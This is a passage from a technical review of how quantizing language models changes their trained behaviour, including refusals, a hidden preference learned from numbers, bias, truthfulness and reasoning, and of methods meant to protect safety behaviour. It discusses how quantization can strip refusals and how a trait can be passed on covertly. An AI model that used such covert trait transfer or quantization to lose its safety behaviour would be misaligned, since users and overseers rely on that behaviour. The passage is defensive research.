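where g is how the behaviour responds to each weight and H is how sharply the loss curves. The loss formula has no term in a alone because the original model already predicts its own replies about as well as it can, so almost any disturbance makes it worse. Reversing E changes the sign of the first expression but not the second. As the error shrinks, the loss also disappears faster than the shift in behaviour. The measurements follow this only roughly, since doubling the error raised the loss about sixfold instead of fourfold.

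This may also explain why quantization methods agree more about damage to ordinary text than about refusals. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pairs of 3- and 4-bit methods on models with 7 to 70 billion weights. The two methods in a pair mostly predicted the same texts badly, with an average correlation of 0.82, so which texts suffer depends largely on the original model. A refusal rate can move up or down, so it is more sensitive to whether individual errors are positive or negative.

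### A preference learned from numbers

Masud and Shefa studied subliminal learning, in which training on another model's output gives a model an unintended preference that the text never mentions. They told a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer pandas and had it continue number sequences. They then trained two students, both rank-8 adapters on the same base model, on 7,500 of these sequences. They trained two control models on sequences from a copy without the instruction.

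Asked for its favourite animal in 50 different ways, a student answered "panda" with an average probability of 53% or 56%, compared with about 17% for the controls. After merging the adapters, Masud and Shefa quantized every model and computed

R = (student − controls at 4 bits) / (student − controls at 16 bits)

An R of 1 means the preference is as strong as before. For example, NF4 left one student at 27.9% and the controls at 18.1%, so R = (27.9 − 18.1)/(53.1 − 17.3) = 0.27.

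The experiment compared NF4 with Half-Quadratic Quantization (HQQ), another method that needs no calibration text. Both quantized the same layers in groups of 64 weights, and their errors differed in size by only about 4%. The table gives results for both students and for two models trained openly on text about liking pandas, whose training stopped when their preference for pandas reached about 51%.

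| Build | Panda probability, number-trained | R, number-trained | R, openly trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 53.1%, 55.8% | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| HQQ, 8-bit | 56.5%, 56.9% | 1.10, 1.03 | 1.03, 1.03 |
| HQQ, 4-bit | 60.9%, 66.9% | 1.23, 1.30 | 0.99, 1.02 |
| NF4, 4-bit | 27.9%, 29.5% | 0.27, 0.30 | 1.04, 0.98 |

One 4-bit method strengthened the hidden preference and the other removed most of it. Shuffling HQQ's errors within their groups produced values of R from 0.22 to 1.58, a range that includes both results. The control models changed by less than two points under the two most extreme shuffles, so those errors weren't raising or lowering every model's preference for pandas.

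The size of the quantization error may still play some part. Random noise as large as HQQ's error lowered the students' panda probability in all three draws, by 1 to 22 points. HQQ's real error raised R to between 1.33 and 1.40 when HQQ also covered the output layer. Reversing the error lowered R to 0.90, which is a smaller change. These results don't have the near-symmetry of Kaya's.

The openly trained preference was much steadier. Its R stayed between 0.98 and 1.19 in ordinary builds and between 0.64 and 1.19 with rearranged errors. But the openly trained models reached the matching strength after 9 training steps, while the number-trained students took 342. The students' weights changed by different amounts, and Masud and Shefa say they cannot separate the effect of hidden training from the effect of a larger update. Stopping both kinds of training at the same update size as well as the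 same preference strength would help.

The experiment covers one model, one harmless preference and two training seeds. It shows that a fine-tuned trait can depend heavily on the quantization method, but not how often this happens or whether harmful traits behave the same way.

### Intact directions and changed behaviour

The panda update itself survived quantization. HQQ and NF4 each preserved more than 99% of its projection, as expected from rounding 16-bit weights to a new grid.

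Even an intact update depends on the rest of the network, which quantization also alters. Masud and Shefa showed this with the output layer, which turns the model's final internal state into scores for each token. Training had not changed that layer, but rounding it alone to 3 bits lowered the students' panda probability to about 42%, while the base model's stayed near 17%.

They also looked for the preference in the average difference between a student's internal activity and the base model's at one middle layer. Under 4-bit HQQ, this difference kept roughly 90% of its orientation and up to 98% of its strength. Random noise of the same size preserved it about as well, but HQQ raised the panda probability and the noise never did.

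The same gap appears in research on refusals. According to Kaya, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) found in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* that the refusal direction survived 8-bit and AWQ quantization with a cosine similarity above 0.99, much as it did in the builds that lost refusals in Kadadekar's audit.

The refusal direction can stay the same while a model's state moves along it. Kaya therefore measured how far along the original refusal direction each model's state was just before the model wrote its next token. A lower value should mean more compliance.

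In the forced start, the position of the standard 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B fell by 0.80, as expected, and the mirrored error raised it by 0.13. But one Gaussian error lowered the position by 0.66 and MXFP4 lowered it by 0.61, and neither made the model significantly more compliant. In the free start, the standard 4-bit build's position fell further, by 1.42, but its behaviour didn't shift. Across 15 versions of the model, the correlation between position and compliance was −0.44 and not significant.

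The match was slightly better for Llama, with a correlation of −0.54 across 14 versions. Yet doubling the rounding error caused Llama's largest fall in compliance while moving its state towards complying. Position along this one direction may contribute to refusal, but it isn't enough to predict which versions will change.

Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) used a broader internal measure in *Silent Alarm*. They counted the words related to danger or refusal that a model's internal state points towards just before it replies. The recognition score is the chance that a harmful prompt brings up more of these words than a harmless prompt with alarming vocabulary, so 0.5 means no recognition. Among six models, 8-bit rounding changed this score by at most 0.011. Rounding to 4 bits changed it by less than 0.01 in four models, but lowered it from 0.895 to about 0.854 in Qwen3-1.7B.

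A combined score that also takes account of words associated with complying fell in three ordinary Qwen3 models at 4 bits, but the share of their replies judged harmful didn't rise. It fell from 20.4% to 18.8% in the smallest model, stayed at 4.8% in the middle one, and fell from 6.7% to 5.4% in the largest. Prosvirnin and colleagues see the internal score as an early warning of weaknesses that harder attacks might expose. Confirming this would require testing with such attacks, since the results on these prompts show no sign of it.

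Rounding to 4 bits had the opposite effect on their sixth model, a version of Qwen3-4B edited to remove its refusals, raising its recognition score from 0.593 to about 0.68. They suggest that quantization partly erased the edit, as it can with unlearning. But harmful replies fell only from 90.4% to 87.5%, and the model still gave no recognizable refusals.

### Narrowly held decisions

Researchers have had more success predicting which individual decisions will change. The useful quantity is the margin, m, which for refusal decisions is the model's score for refusing minus its score for complying. The model refuses when the margin is positive, and when it is near zero, a small change in the scores could reverse the decision.

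Suppose that quantization adds random noise to the margin, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The chance that the decision flips is then

P(flip) = Φ(−|m|/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A decision at the boundary flips half the time. At a distance of one σ, 16% flip, and at two σ, about 2%. *QuantiBias* (2026) uses this argument to explain why refusals of plainly harmful requests often survive rounding. Safety training targets such requests directly and gives them wide margins, whereas behaviour that the model settles narrowly flips first.

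*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tested the formula on reward models choosing the better of two answers. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, between 88.9% and 100% of the flips had a margin smaller than two σ. The formula also predicts that decisions with a margin near zero flip about half the time. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) found that 47% and 51% of the closest decisions flipped in two language models that generate many tokens at once, with weights and activations both rounded to 4 bits.

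Confident decisions can flip too. In one model tested in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), 86% to 100% of the flips, depending on the build, occurred on the 16.3% of questions where the original put less than 70% probability on its top choice. Yet the NVFP4 build still reversed 11 of the 18,125 decisions that the original had made with at least 90% confidence. The formula fails more seriously for language models used as judges. For a 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B, *The Vulnerability Window* predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did, including many with margins of three to five σ.

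Random noise can also change a refusal rate even if it favours neither refusing nor answering. If 100 refused requests and 50 answered ones each lie one σ from the boundary, 16 refusals will become answers and 8 answers will become refusals, leaving 8 fewer refusals. Any noise of that size would have this effect, so Kaya's random errors should have shifted the models in a consistent direction, but on average they barely shifted them.

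Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) propose a different mechanism in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*. According to Kaya's summary of their study of 16 models, quantization shrinks margins instead of adding random noise, and affects some kinds of decision more than others. If every margin shrank to 80% of its size, a refusal's margin of 2 would become 1.6, and its probability under random sampling at temperature 1 would fall from 88% to 83%. But a model that always took the higher-scoring of two options would make the same choices as before. Shrinking alone therefore doesn't easily explain Kaya's shifts, which appeared without random sampling.

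Razan and Shivam (2026), in *A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips under Post-Training Quantization*, compared real 4-bit errors with random noise in the weights, using the margin for the first token of a reply. According to Kaya, the refusals that broke were those that had the smallest margins in the original model, as the noise formula predicts, but real rounding flipped more decisions than the noise did.

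One explanation that fits both this result and Kaya's is that a rounding error moves many margins together:

new margin = m + c + noise

The shared push c depends on the particular error and reverses when the error does, while the noise differs from prompt to prompt. Decisions with narrow margins would still flip first, but c would determine whether the model refuses less or more often. Measuring the margins for each prompt in Kaya's real, mirrored and shuffled copies would show whether such a push exists and whether the margins also shrink.

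## What happens to bias, truthfulness and reasoning?

Rounding a model's weights to 4 bits changes nearly all of them, but scores on ordinary tests usually fall by only a point or two. Scores on hard reasoning problems fall more, mainly at 3 bits and below. The evidence on bias is less settled, because many individual answers change while the average bias score may rise, fall or stay the same.

### Why rounding errors stay small

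In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) quantized Qwen3-32B to NVFP4 with round-to-nearest. The model's average score on six tests fell by only 0.43 percentage points.

Some of the network's protection against rounding error must come from training, because the closeness of the rounded weights to the originals doesn't fully explain it. Rounding changed the weights of an untrained copy of the network, which were random, by almost the same proportion, but the error in the copy's final internal state was 5.5 times as large.

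Each layer adds its own contribution to the model's internal state. If e is the error inherited from earlier layers and d is the error in the new contribution, the squared size of the combined error is

‖e + d‖² = ‖e‖² + ‖d‖² + 2e·d

In the random network, e and d are nearly at right angles, so the last term is close to zero. In the trained network, it is usually negative. For example, if e has size 3 and d has size 2, they combine at right angles to give an error of √13, or about 3.6. If the last term cancels half of ‖d‖², the error is √11, or about 3.3. Over the first 48 of Qwen3-32B's 64 layers, the last term cancelled 50.2% of the squared error that the layers added.

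When Chen and colleagues removed this opposition in layers 17 to 48, the final relative error almost tripled. Nearly all of the cancellation came from how a layer responds to errors in its input, and almost none came from rounding its own weights. Trained layers therefore partly correct the errors they receive. The same pattern appeared with GPTQ and AWQ, and when activations were quantized to 4 bits.

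The output layer reduces the damage further. Rounding rotated the final internal state by about 12.5 degrees but changed its angle to a typical token's direction by only 0.16 degrees, because in thousands of dimensions most of the movement is perpendicular to that direction. The scores of the most probable tokens changed least.

Even so, the most probable token changed at 8% to 13% of positions. Chen and colleagues gave both models the same preceding text at every position, so their results don't show how these changes accumulate when a model continues from its own output.

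### Degradation and collapse

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, argue that quantized models fail in two ways. They tested factual recall in four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using prompts such as "The capital of [X] is".

Models quantized to 4 or 3 bits showed signal degradation, in which the right answer still emerged in the middle and later layers, but more weakly, and another token could outrank it. When a 4-bit model was wrong, the right answer was typically still among its top five tokens. Models quantized to 2 bits showed computation collapse, in which the right answer never emerged. Its rank fell into the thousands, and the models tended to produce common words such as "the".

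Repairs worked only for the degradation seen at 4 bits. Keeping the first two layers of Llama-3.1-8B at 8 bits recovered 68% of the facts that the 4-bit model had lost. The 2-bit models seemed unlikely to recover without further training. Rounding only the first two layers to 2 bits, with the rest at 16, cut accuracy from 100% to 42% on facts that the fully 4-bit model still recalled.

The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on general knowledge (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

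| Precision | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 63.42 | 56.79 |
| 4 bits | 61.44 | 51.33 |
| 3 bits | 49.11 | 10.16 |
| 2 bits | 24.18 | 0.99 |

The 3-bit model lost most of its ability to solve these problems. Even at 4 bits, Llama got wrong 27% of the facts it had recalled at 16 bits, compared with about 12% for the other three models. Those figures don't count facts that a model recalled only at 4 bits. Zhou and colleagues caution that the two modes are not strictly tied to bit width, so a better method might avoid collapse at 2 bits.

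### Long reasoning and code

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, which gives rounding errors more chances to cause a mistake. If a model had a 2% chance of making a mistake that ruins the answer in every 1,000 tokens, 96% of its 2,000-token answers would avoid such a mistake, but only 77% of its 13,000-token answers would.

*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports results for tasks that need answers of very different lengths. The table shows one reasoning model before and after GPTQ. Answer length is measured on the 16-bit model and given as a multiple of its average on GSM8K. GPQA covers graduate-level science, AIME competition mathematics, and LiveCodeBench competitive programming.

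| Test | Answer length | 16-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.0 | 91.1 | 91.1 | 90.1 |
| MATH | 2.1 | 93.2 | 92.6 | 91.0 |
| GPQA | 5.2 | 50.0 | 58.1 | 41.9 |
| AIME | 6.7 | 45.6 | 45.6 | 30.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 8.7 | 37.7 | 38.4 | 27.2 |

The 4-bit results show no sign of a general loss. At 3 bits, scores fell by 8 to 16 points on the three tests with long answers, but by only 1 or 2 points on the two with shorter answers. The GPQA score is noisy, as its 8-point rise at 4 bits suggests, but AWQ caused similar losses on AIME and LiveCodeBench at 3 bits. This model also still scored 90.1% on GSM8K at a bit width where Llama-3.1-8B fell to 10.16%, so the bit width at which accuracy drops depends heavily on the model.

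Hard problems tend to need long answers, so it is difficult to tell whether difficulty or length causes the loss of accuracy. *Right On Q* (2026), which trains models to work at 2 and 3 bits, favours length as the cause. It explains that a model builds on its own output for thousands of tokens, so small errors compound into wrong or unfinished solutions. Its largest improvements over other methods were mostly on AIME and LiveCodeBench.

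*Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) also found larger losses on harder tasks, and in reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning. It nevertheless recommends 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, or 8 bits for both, as lossless. Rounding both weights and activations to 4 bits is riskier. In *CodeQuant2* (2026), existing methods that did this caused large drops on AIME in Qwen3 reasoning models. The choice of method also mattered, as two successive versions of the same technique differed by 15 points on LiveCodeBench.

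Quantized reasoning models also tend to write longer answers, an effect that *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) calls token inflation. The 3-bit GPTQ model in the table wrote answers 22% longer on average than the original, which offsets some of the saving from quantization. The extra text doesn't seem to help. A penalty that shortened this model's answers by 13% raised its average accuracy by 2.2 points, although that gain is close to the noise.

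In code generation, 4-bit models mostly still produce correct programs. *Quantize with Confidence?* (Afrin, Haque and Mastropaolo, 2026) compared six 4-bit methods on two coding models with 7 billion weights each. AQLM, which stores groups of weights as entries in a learned codebook, matched or beat the original models. QuIP#, which spreads out the rounding error by mixing the weights first, lost the most accuracy, particularly on complex prompts. The code's security stayed stable, but AWQ led to more maintainability problems in Java.

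A stable score can also hide changes in how a model works. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested coding agents that run and revise their programs. Quantization to 4 bits could leave final accuracy unchanged while altering the steps the agents took, how they used tools and how they failed.

### Stereotypes in open-ended answers

A Tech Policy Press article, drawing on Emilio Ferrara's benchmark *QuantiBias*, reported stereotypes in about a quarter of a quantized model's open-ended answers. Ferrara used 320 requests in eight languages that could prompt a stereotype without asking for one. In one, a landlord wants advice about tenants behind on rent, some of them students and some middle-aged.

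The main tests covered Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B. The table shows percentages for Qwen, with the bits per weight Ferrara measured in each file. BBQ is a multiple-choice test of social bias, and MMLU-Redux tests knowledge. Two judge models, Claude Sonnet 5 and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, scored the open-ended answers.

| Measure | 16 bits | 5.2 bits | 2.8 bits | 1.1 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 97.9 | 97.8 | 98.4 | 97.7 |
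| Unbiased answers on BBQ | 97.2 | 97.0 | 97.4 | 96.8 |
| MMLU-Redux | 94.7 | 95.2 | 93.4 | 87.7 |
| Stereotypes, Claude as judge | not run | 23.8 | 26.7 | 26.6 |
| Stereotypes, Qwen as judge | not run | 4.2 | 5.3 | 7.8 |

A model can therefore pass the refusal and multiple-choice checks and still give stereotyped answers to open-ended questions. But Ferrara did not run the open-ended test on the original 16-bit model, which may have given just as many stereotyped answers, so the one-in-four figure cannot be attributed to quantization.

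Ferrara calls any rise in biased answers with compression provisional, because it depends on the judge. The rate nearly doubled when Qwen3-8B judged the answers but stayed roughly flat when Claude did. Qwen3-8B is the less reliable of the two. An independent judge rated 48 answers that Qwen3-8B had flagged and found no biased content in ten of them. In five other model families, the differences between 8-bit and 2-bit builds were within the margin of error under both judges.

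A second open-ended benchmark, CEB, gives better evidence of a rise in bias. Between the 5.2-bit and 2.8-bit builds of Qwen, the share of continuations judged biased rose from 13.5% to 23.0% with Claude as the judge, and from 3.5% to 21.9% with Qwen3-8B. This comparison also lacks a 16-bit baseline, and it covers only one model.

Letting the models reason before answering roughly halved the rate of stereotypes in Qwen but made little difference in Gemma. These figures come from the Qwen3-8B judge, so they are less certain than the contrast between the models suggests.

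### Fewer answers of "unknown"

BBQ includes questions whose answers are not in the given text, such as which of two people was forgetful when the text mentions only their ages. The correct choice is "unknown". In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) asked three chat models 12,148 of these questions, five times each, at five levels of precision.

They looked at questions where the 16-bit model never chose the stereotyped answer and calculated the share that received at least one such answer after quantization. The table lists these shares, with the rise in perplexity in brackets.

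| Model | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% (0.05%) | 0.3% (0.4%) | 2.2% (4.0%) | 6.0% (27.5%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% (0.05%) | 0.9% (0.4%) | 5.6% (2.8%) | 17.7% (10.2%) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% (−0.2%) | 1.3% (1.5%) | 3.4% (10.5%) | 21.1% (83.3%) |

Some questions would get a stereotyped answer if the model were simply sampled again. The 8-bit results suggest that this happens for less than 1% of questions, so the 4-bit and 3-bit figures reflect a real change.

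Rath and Maliakkal conclude that quantized models fall back on stereotypes learned in pretraining. Their averages suggest something less specific. From 16 to 3 bits, stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2% and "unknown" fell from 76.4% to 63.1%. Each question has three options, so the remaining answers, which go against the stereotype, must have risen from 6.1% to 12.7%. The lost "unknown" answers split almost equally between the two groups:

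13.3 = 6.7 + 6.6

On average, the models guessed more often, but their extra guesses did not favour the stereotype. At 3 bits, they also gave the stereotyped answer less often to questions that had always received it. Mistral may be an exception, because it ended up choosing the stereotype more than a third of the time, which is more than random guessing would produce. Guessing about people without evidence is still a fault, and instruction tuning had trained these models to avoid it.

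### Bias measures that disagree

*How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) applied GPTQ, AWQ and SmoothQuant to four models. SmoothQuant rounds activations as well as weights. The table shows some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The BBQ score measures how far answers to the unanswerable questions lean towards stereotypes, with 0 meaning no lean. The toxicity column shows the share of continuations that were toxic.

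| Build | MMLU | BBQ bias | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.1 | 3.8 | 88.9 |
| GPTQ, 8-bit | 62.9 | 5.9 | 89.4 |
| AWQ, 8-bit | 62.0 | 5.7 | 88.2 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 58.5 | 6.3 | 87.0 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 64.8 | 7.0 | 76.6 |
| AWQ, 3-bit | 42.6 | 13.0 | 52.4 |
| SmoothQuant, 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations | 47.5 | 2.3 | 24.8 |

Stereotyping rose in every weight-only build but fell in the SmoothQuant build, which had lost a quarter of its MMLU score. Toxicity also fell sharply in the most damaged builds, but this may not be a real improvement, because those builds were worse at following instructions and gave fewer useful answers.

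Whether quantization appears to reduce or increase bias can depend on how bias is measured. One test counts how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its opposite. Strong quantization moved this share closer to half, which looks like less bias. But both sentences also became less probable, so Marcuzzi and colleagues interpret the change as greater uncertainty. In generated text, stereotypes and unfair decisions tended to increase slightly.

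Even that trend is uneven. In a test where the model predicts people's income, Llama's gap between men and women rose from 6.1 to 13.8 with 8-bit GPTQ but fell to 0.2 with 4-bit GPTQ. The test has only 200 prompts, so chance may explain much of this.

Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, compared 50 quantized models across 13 datasets and found no overall increase or decrease in bias, with changes centred on zero. After correction for multiple tests, 11.4% of the average bias scores had changed significantly. Individual answers were much less stable than the averages. In one dataset, 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased without a significant change in the average.

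Quantization was 3 to 11 times more likely to change answers that the original model was unsure about than confident ones. When Hua and colleagues trained models to be less certain before quantizing them, more answers changed, which supports a causal link between uncertainty and changed answers. Larger models were not consistently more stable. Average scores changed significantly in about 2% of cases at 8 bits, compared with 9% to 13% for the 4-bit methods.

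Averages can also hide opposite effects on different groups. Across the quantized versions of Qwen2.5-14B, biased answers about short people fell by 10.3%, while those about men rose by 7%. With so many groups and versions to compare, some large differences will occur by chance, so a developer should repeat the test before acting on one of them.

### Truthfulness

Direct measurements of truthfulness are scarcer. TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people answer with a common misconception. Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B on the multiple-choice version, where it scored 38.80 at 16 bits and 39.17 in NVFP4. The difference is well within the uncertainty of about 1.7 points. As with refusals, a multiple-choice score may miss errors in free text.

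Older evidence on free text is less reassuring. Rath and Maliakkal report that *The Dawn After the Dark*, a 2024 study of Llama 2 chat models, found little effect on hallucination (plausible but false statements) at 8 bits but a noticeable increase at 4 bits, in fields including biomedicine and finance.

*ProQuant* (2026) measured hallucination in Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about images. Its score on HallusionBench, where higher is better, was 51.2 at 16 bits, 50.4 with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, and 43.8 with 4-bit weights and activations. The quantized versions had gone through quantization-aware training, so simple rounding might lower the score more.

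### Does trained behaviour fail before capability?

In some models, quantization increases bias or reduces refusals with little loss of general ability. The 4-bit AWQ build of Llama scored slightly higher than the original on MMLU, but its BBQ bias score nearly doubled. Even 8-bit GPTQ raised the bias score with almost no loss of knowledge. The builds in Kadadekar's audit that wrote well but refused far less are a more serious example. *QuantiBias* may provide another, since the CEB score rose while MMLU-Redux fell by less than two points between the same two builds.

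In other results, capability fell more than behaviour changed. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that 3-bit AWQ lowered Qwen2.5-14B's MMLU score by 5.1 points but left its BBQ bias score unchanged. Ferrara's 1.1-bit Qwen lost seven points on MMLU-Redux but refused harmful requests as reliably as the original. At 3 bits, a reasoning model can lose a third of its AIME score, a larger relative change than many of the behavioural changes at that width.

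Rath and Maliakkal's study found new stereotyped answers on 2.2% to 5.6% of questions at 4 bits, but this is not clear evidence that bias training is more fragile than knowledge. Bias seems to appear before capability loss, but the study uses different measures for the two: the share of individual answers that changed for bias, and the change in average perplexity for capability. Individual capability answers also change even when the average is stable. In work by Dutta and colleagues, which Rath and Maliakkal cite, accuracy fell by less than 2% although 5% to 16% of the answers changed.

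## Can quantization be done so that it protects trained behaviour?

Several methods help models keep refusing harmful requests after quantization, and in some tests they bring a 4-bit model's safety scores close to the original model's. However, each group has mostly tested its own method, and the main results don't show whether protected models also refuse harmless requests more often.

Ordinary post-training quantization minimizes reconstruction error, the difference between a layer's outputs before and after rounding. Its objective does not include the model's behaviour. Errors of the same size can shift refusals in opposite directions, as Kaya's mirrored errors did, so a quantizer could select from roundings of similar accuracy one that preserves behaviour.

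Delta-aware quantization and merge-aware fine-tuning are designed to preserve the fine-tuning update when weights are rounded. The methods below use safety data, a model's predictions or its internal activity to identify what to protect, and can be applied before, during or after quantization.

### Adding the base model to the loss

*Alignment-Aware Quantization for LLM Safety* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) has the clearest test of the usual objective. The researchers rounded the weights and activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 4 bits, using the same software each time and changing only the loss. SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. The last row shows their own method, which a revised version of the paper calls Contrastive Alignment Quantization (CAQ).

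| Loss | Squared output error | Perplexity | MMLU | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (16-bit original) | – | 7.23 | 68.25 | 62.6 |
| Squared error | 0.4374 | 8.37 | 62.21 | 57.2 |
| KL divergence, all tokens | 0.4489 | 8.28 | 62.33 | 58.0 |
| KL divergence, likely tokens | 0.4568 | 8.29 | 62.78 | 57.5 |
| CAQ | 0.4564 | 8.41 | 62.73 | 60.1 |

The build with the smallest output error had the lowest safety score, and CAQ had the highest safety score despite the worst perplexity.

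CAQ leaves the model's weights frozen and learns a transformation T for each layer. It relies on the identity

WX = (WT)(T⁻¹X)

T affects the output only through rounding, by determining which numbers the quantizer rounds and so which errors it makes. AWQ's scaling of important channels is a simple case of this.

To choose T, CAQ compares the quantized model with two 16-bit models, the aligned chat model and the pretrained base model it came from:

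L = KL(p_aligned ‖ p_quantized) − α · KL(p_base ‖ p_quantized)

The first term covers the 500 tokens to which the aligned model assigns the highest probabilities, and it shrinks as the quantized model's predictions approach the aligned model's. The second term covers the 500 tokens whose probabilities differ most between the aligned and base models. Because of the minus sign, the loss also falls as the quantized model's predictions move away from the base model's. Wee and colleagues set α to 0.75 and used 128 samples of Wikipedia text, with no safety data.

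The loss is flawed because it can keep falling after the quantized model has matched the aligned one. For example, suppose a reply can begin in only two ways, and the aligned model refuses with a probability of 90% and the base model with 30%. The loss is then −0.14 if the quantized model refuses with a probability of 70%, −0.77 at 90% and −1.82 at 99%. The same happens with α = 1, where Wee and colleagues claim an exact match is best.

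In practice, T can change the model only through its rounding errors, which limits the effect. Restricting the second term to 500 tokens also helped. At α = 1, perplexity was 8.43 with the restriction and 69,031 when both terms covered the whole vocabulary.

The next table gives SafetyBench scores for four chat models. OSTQuant is the method that CAQ builds on, with its usual loss.

| Model | 16-bit | OSTQuant, 4-bit | CAQ, 4-bit |
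|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | 57.1 | 57.8 |
| Qwen2-7B | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 |

Llama-3.1-8B gained 2.6 points on SafetyBench, but Wee and colleagues also used this model's SafetyBench scores to compare values of α and numbers of tokens. It scored 58.1 at α = 0.5 and 59.0 at α = 1, so part of the gain probably comes from picking the best setting. The other three models gained 0.3 to 0.8 points. SafetyBench has about 11,000 questions, so each score has a standard error of roughly half a point, and the smaller gains could be chance.

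SafetyBench is also an imperfect measure of what safety training added. On its questions about offensive content, the base Llama-3.1-8B scored 69.4 and the aligned model only 56.8. The largest part of CAQ's gain came from questions on privacy and property, where the score rose from 50.0 to 58.4. A multiple-choice score can also stay the same after a model loses its refusals, as it did for Kharinaev and colleagues' "abliterated" Llama. AdvBench's harmful requests are a more relevant test here. Wee and colleagues ran it on one model, Qwen2-7B, and the CAQ build had the lowest attack success rate of the 4-bit builds.

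### Keeping the critical weights at 16 bits

Another approach is to find the weights that matter most for safety and leave them unrounded. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* scores each weight by

score = (I_safe − βI_general) + (I_fair − βI_general)

Each I is the average squared gradient of a loss, which shows how much that loss changes when the weight changes slightly. The safety loss uses AdvBench, and the fairness loss measures how differently the model rates a stereotype and its opposite. Each general loss uses ordinary text of a similar form. The method needs 128 examples from each dataset. It keeps the top 60% of weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4.

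Because the score subtracts general sensitivity, the method can round a weight that safety depends on more before one that it depends on less. With β = 1, a weight with a safety sensitivity of 5, a fairness sensitivity of 2 and a general sensitivity of 3 in both terms scores (5 − 3) + (2 − 3) = 1. A weight with sensitivities of 9, 8 and 10 scores (9 − 10) + (8 − 10) = −3, so the method rounds it first.

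A control experiment shows that fairness depends on which weights are protected. When the researchers reversed the fairness score, protecting the weights most important for general ability, fairness fell below that of ordinary AWQ. Keeping 60% of the weights at 16 bits therefore doesn't explain the fairness results by itself. The researchers did not report the same control for safety.

They tested safety with MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests available in several languages. A language model sorted the answers into safe, unsafe and invalid (irrelevant or incomprehensible). The table shows the percentage of safe answers. "Protected" means AWQ with the critical weights kept at 16 bits.

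| Model and language | 16-bit | FP8 | GPTQ, 4-bit | AWQ, 4-bit | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, English | 92.9 | 92.4 | 93.4 | 93.7 | 92.5 |
| Gemma-7B, Korean | 50.9 | 48.5 | 43.9 | 45.3 | 54.5 |
| Gemma-7B, Arabic | 57.1 | 57.7 | 55.8 | 56.0 | 62.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, English | 83.3 | 82.3 | 78.7 | 80.6 | 90.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Korean | 15.2 | 14.6 | 6.9 | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Arabic | 31.9 | 30.4 | 15.3 | 24.7 | 89.1 |
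| Qwen2.5-7B, English | 87.1 | 86.7 | 87.0 | 87.7 | 88.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Korean | 81.3 | 81.0 | 74.5 | 80.2 | 90.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Arabic | 81.4 | 79.2 | 72.3 | 77.6 | 89.1 |

Under the 4-bit methods, safe answers fell more in Korean and Arabic than in English, but unsafe answers did not always rise. With AWQ, Llama's safe answers in Korean fell by 5.6 points, and its unsafe answers also fell, from 26.3% to 22.4%. Invalid answers rose from 58.1% to 67.6%, so the model mostly got worse at Korean. With GPTQ, Qwen's unsafe answers in Korean did rise, from 10.5% to 13.7%.

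The protected Llama's Korean score is more than four times the original's. Preserving the original's weights cannot explain the increase, since the original rarely gave a safe answer. The remaining rounding error may have made the model more likely to refuse, or the protected build may have produced fewer invalid answers. The paper breaks down the Korean answers only for the ordinary builds.

The study also compares static quantization, which fixes its settings in advance, with dynamic quantization, which sets the scales for activations while the model runs. The dynamic methods, FP8 and LLM.int8(), stayed closer to the original models, but bit width probably explains much of the difference. Both dynamic methods use 8 bits, while two of the three static methods, GPTQ and AWQ, use 4. The third static method, SmoothQuant, also uses 8 bits, and it was almost as stable as the dynamic methods on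 Llama and Qwen. On Gemma, however, nearly every answer from the SmoothQuant model was invalid.

Protection has a high cost in memory. Keeping 60% of the weights at 16 bits gives an average of

0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight

before counting the record of which weights are which. A model with 8 billion weights would take up about 11.2 gigabytes, compared with 8 in FP8, which already behaves much like the original. Keeping only 20% at 16 bits lowers the average to 6.4 bits. In that setting, Llama's attack success rate on HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful requests, was 6.7%, still below the original's 9.7%. Its SafetyBench score fell from 76.5 to 73.8, however.

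### Patching a model after quantization

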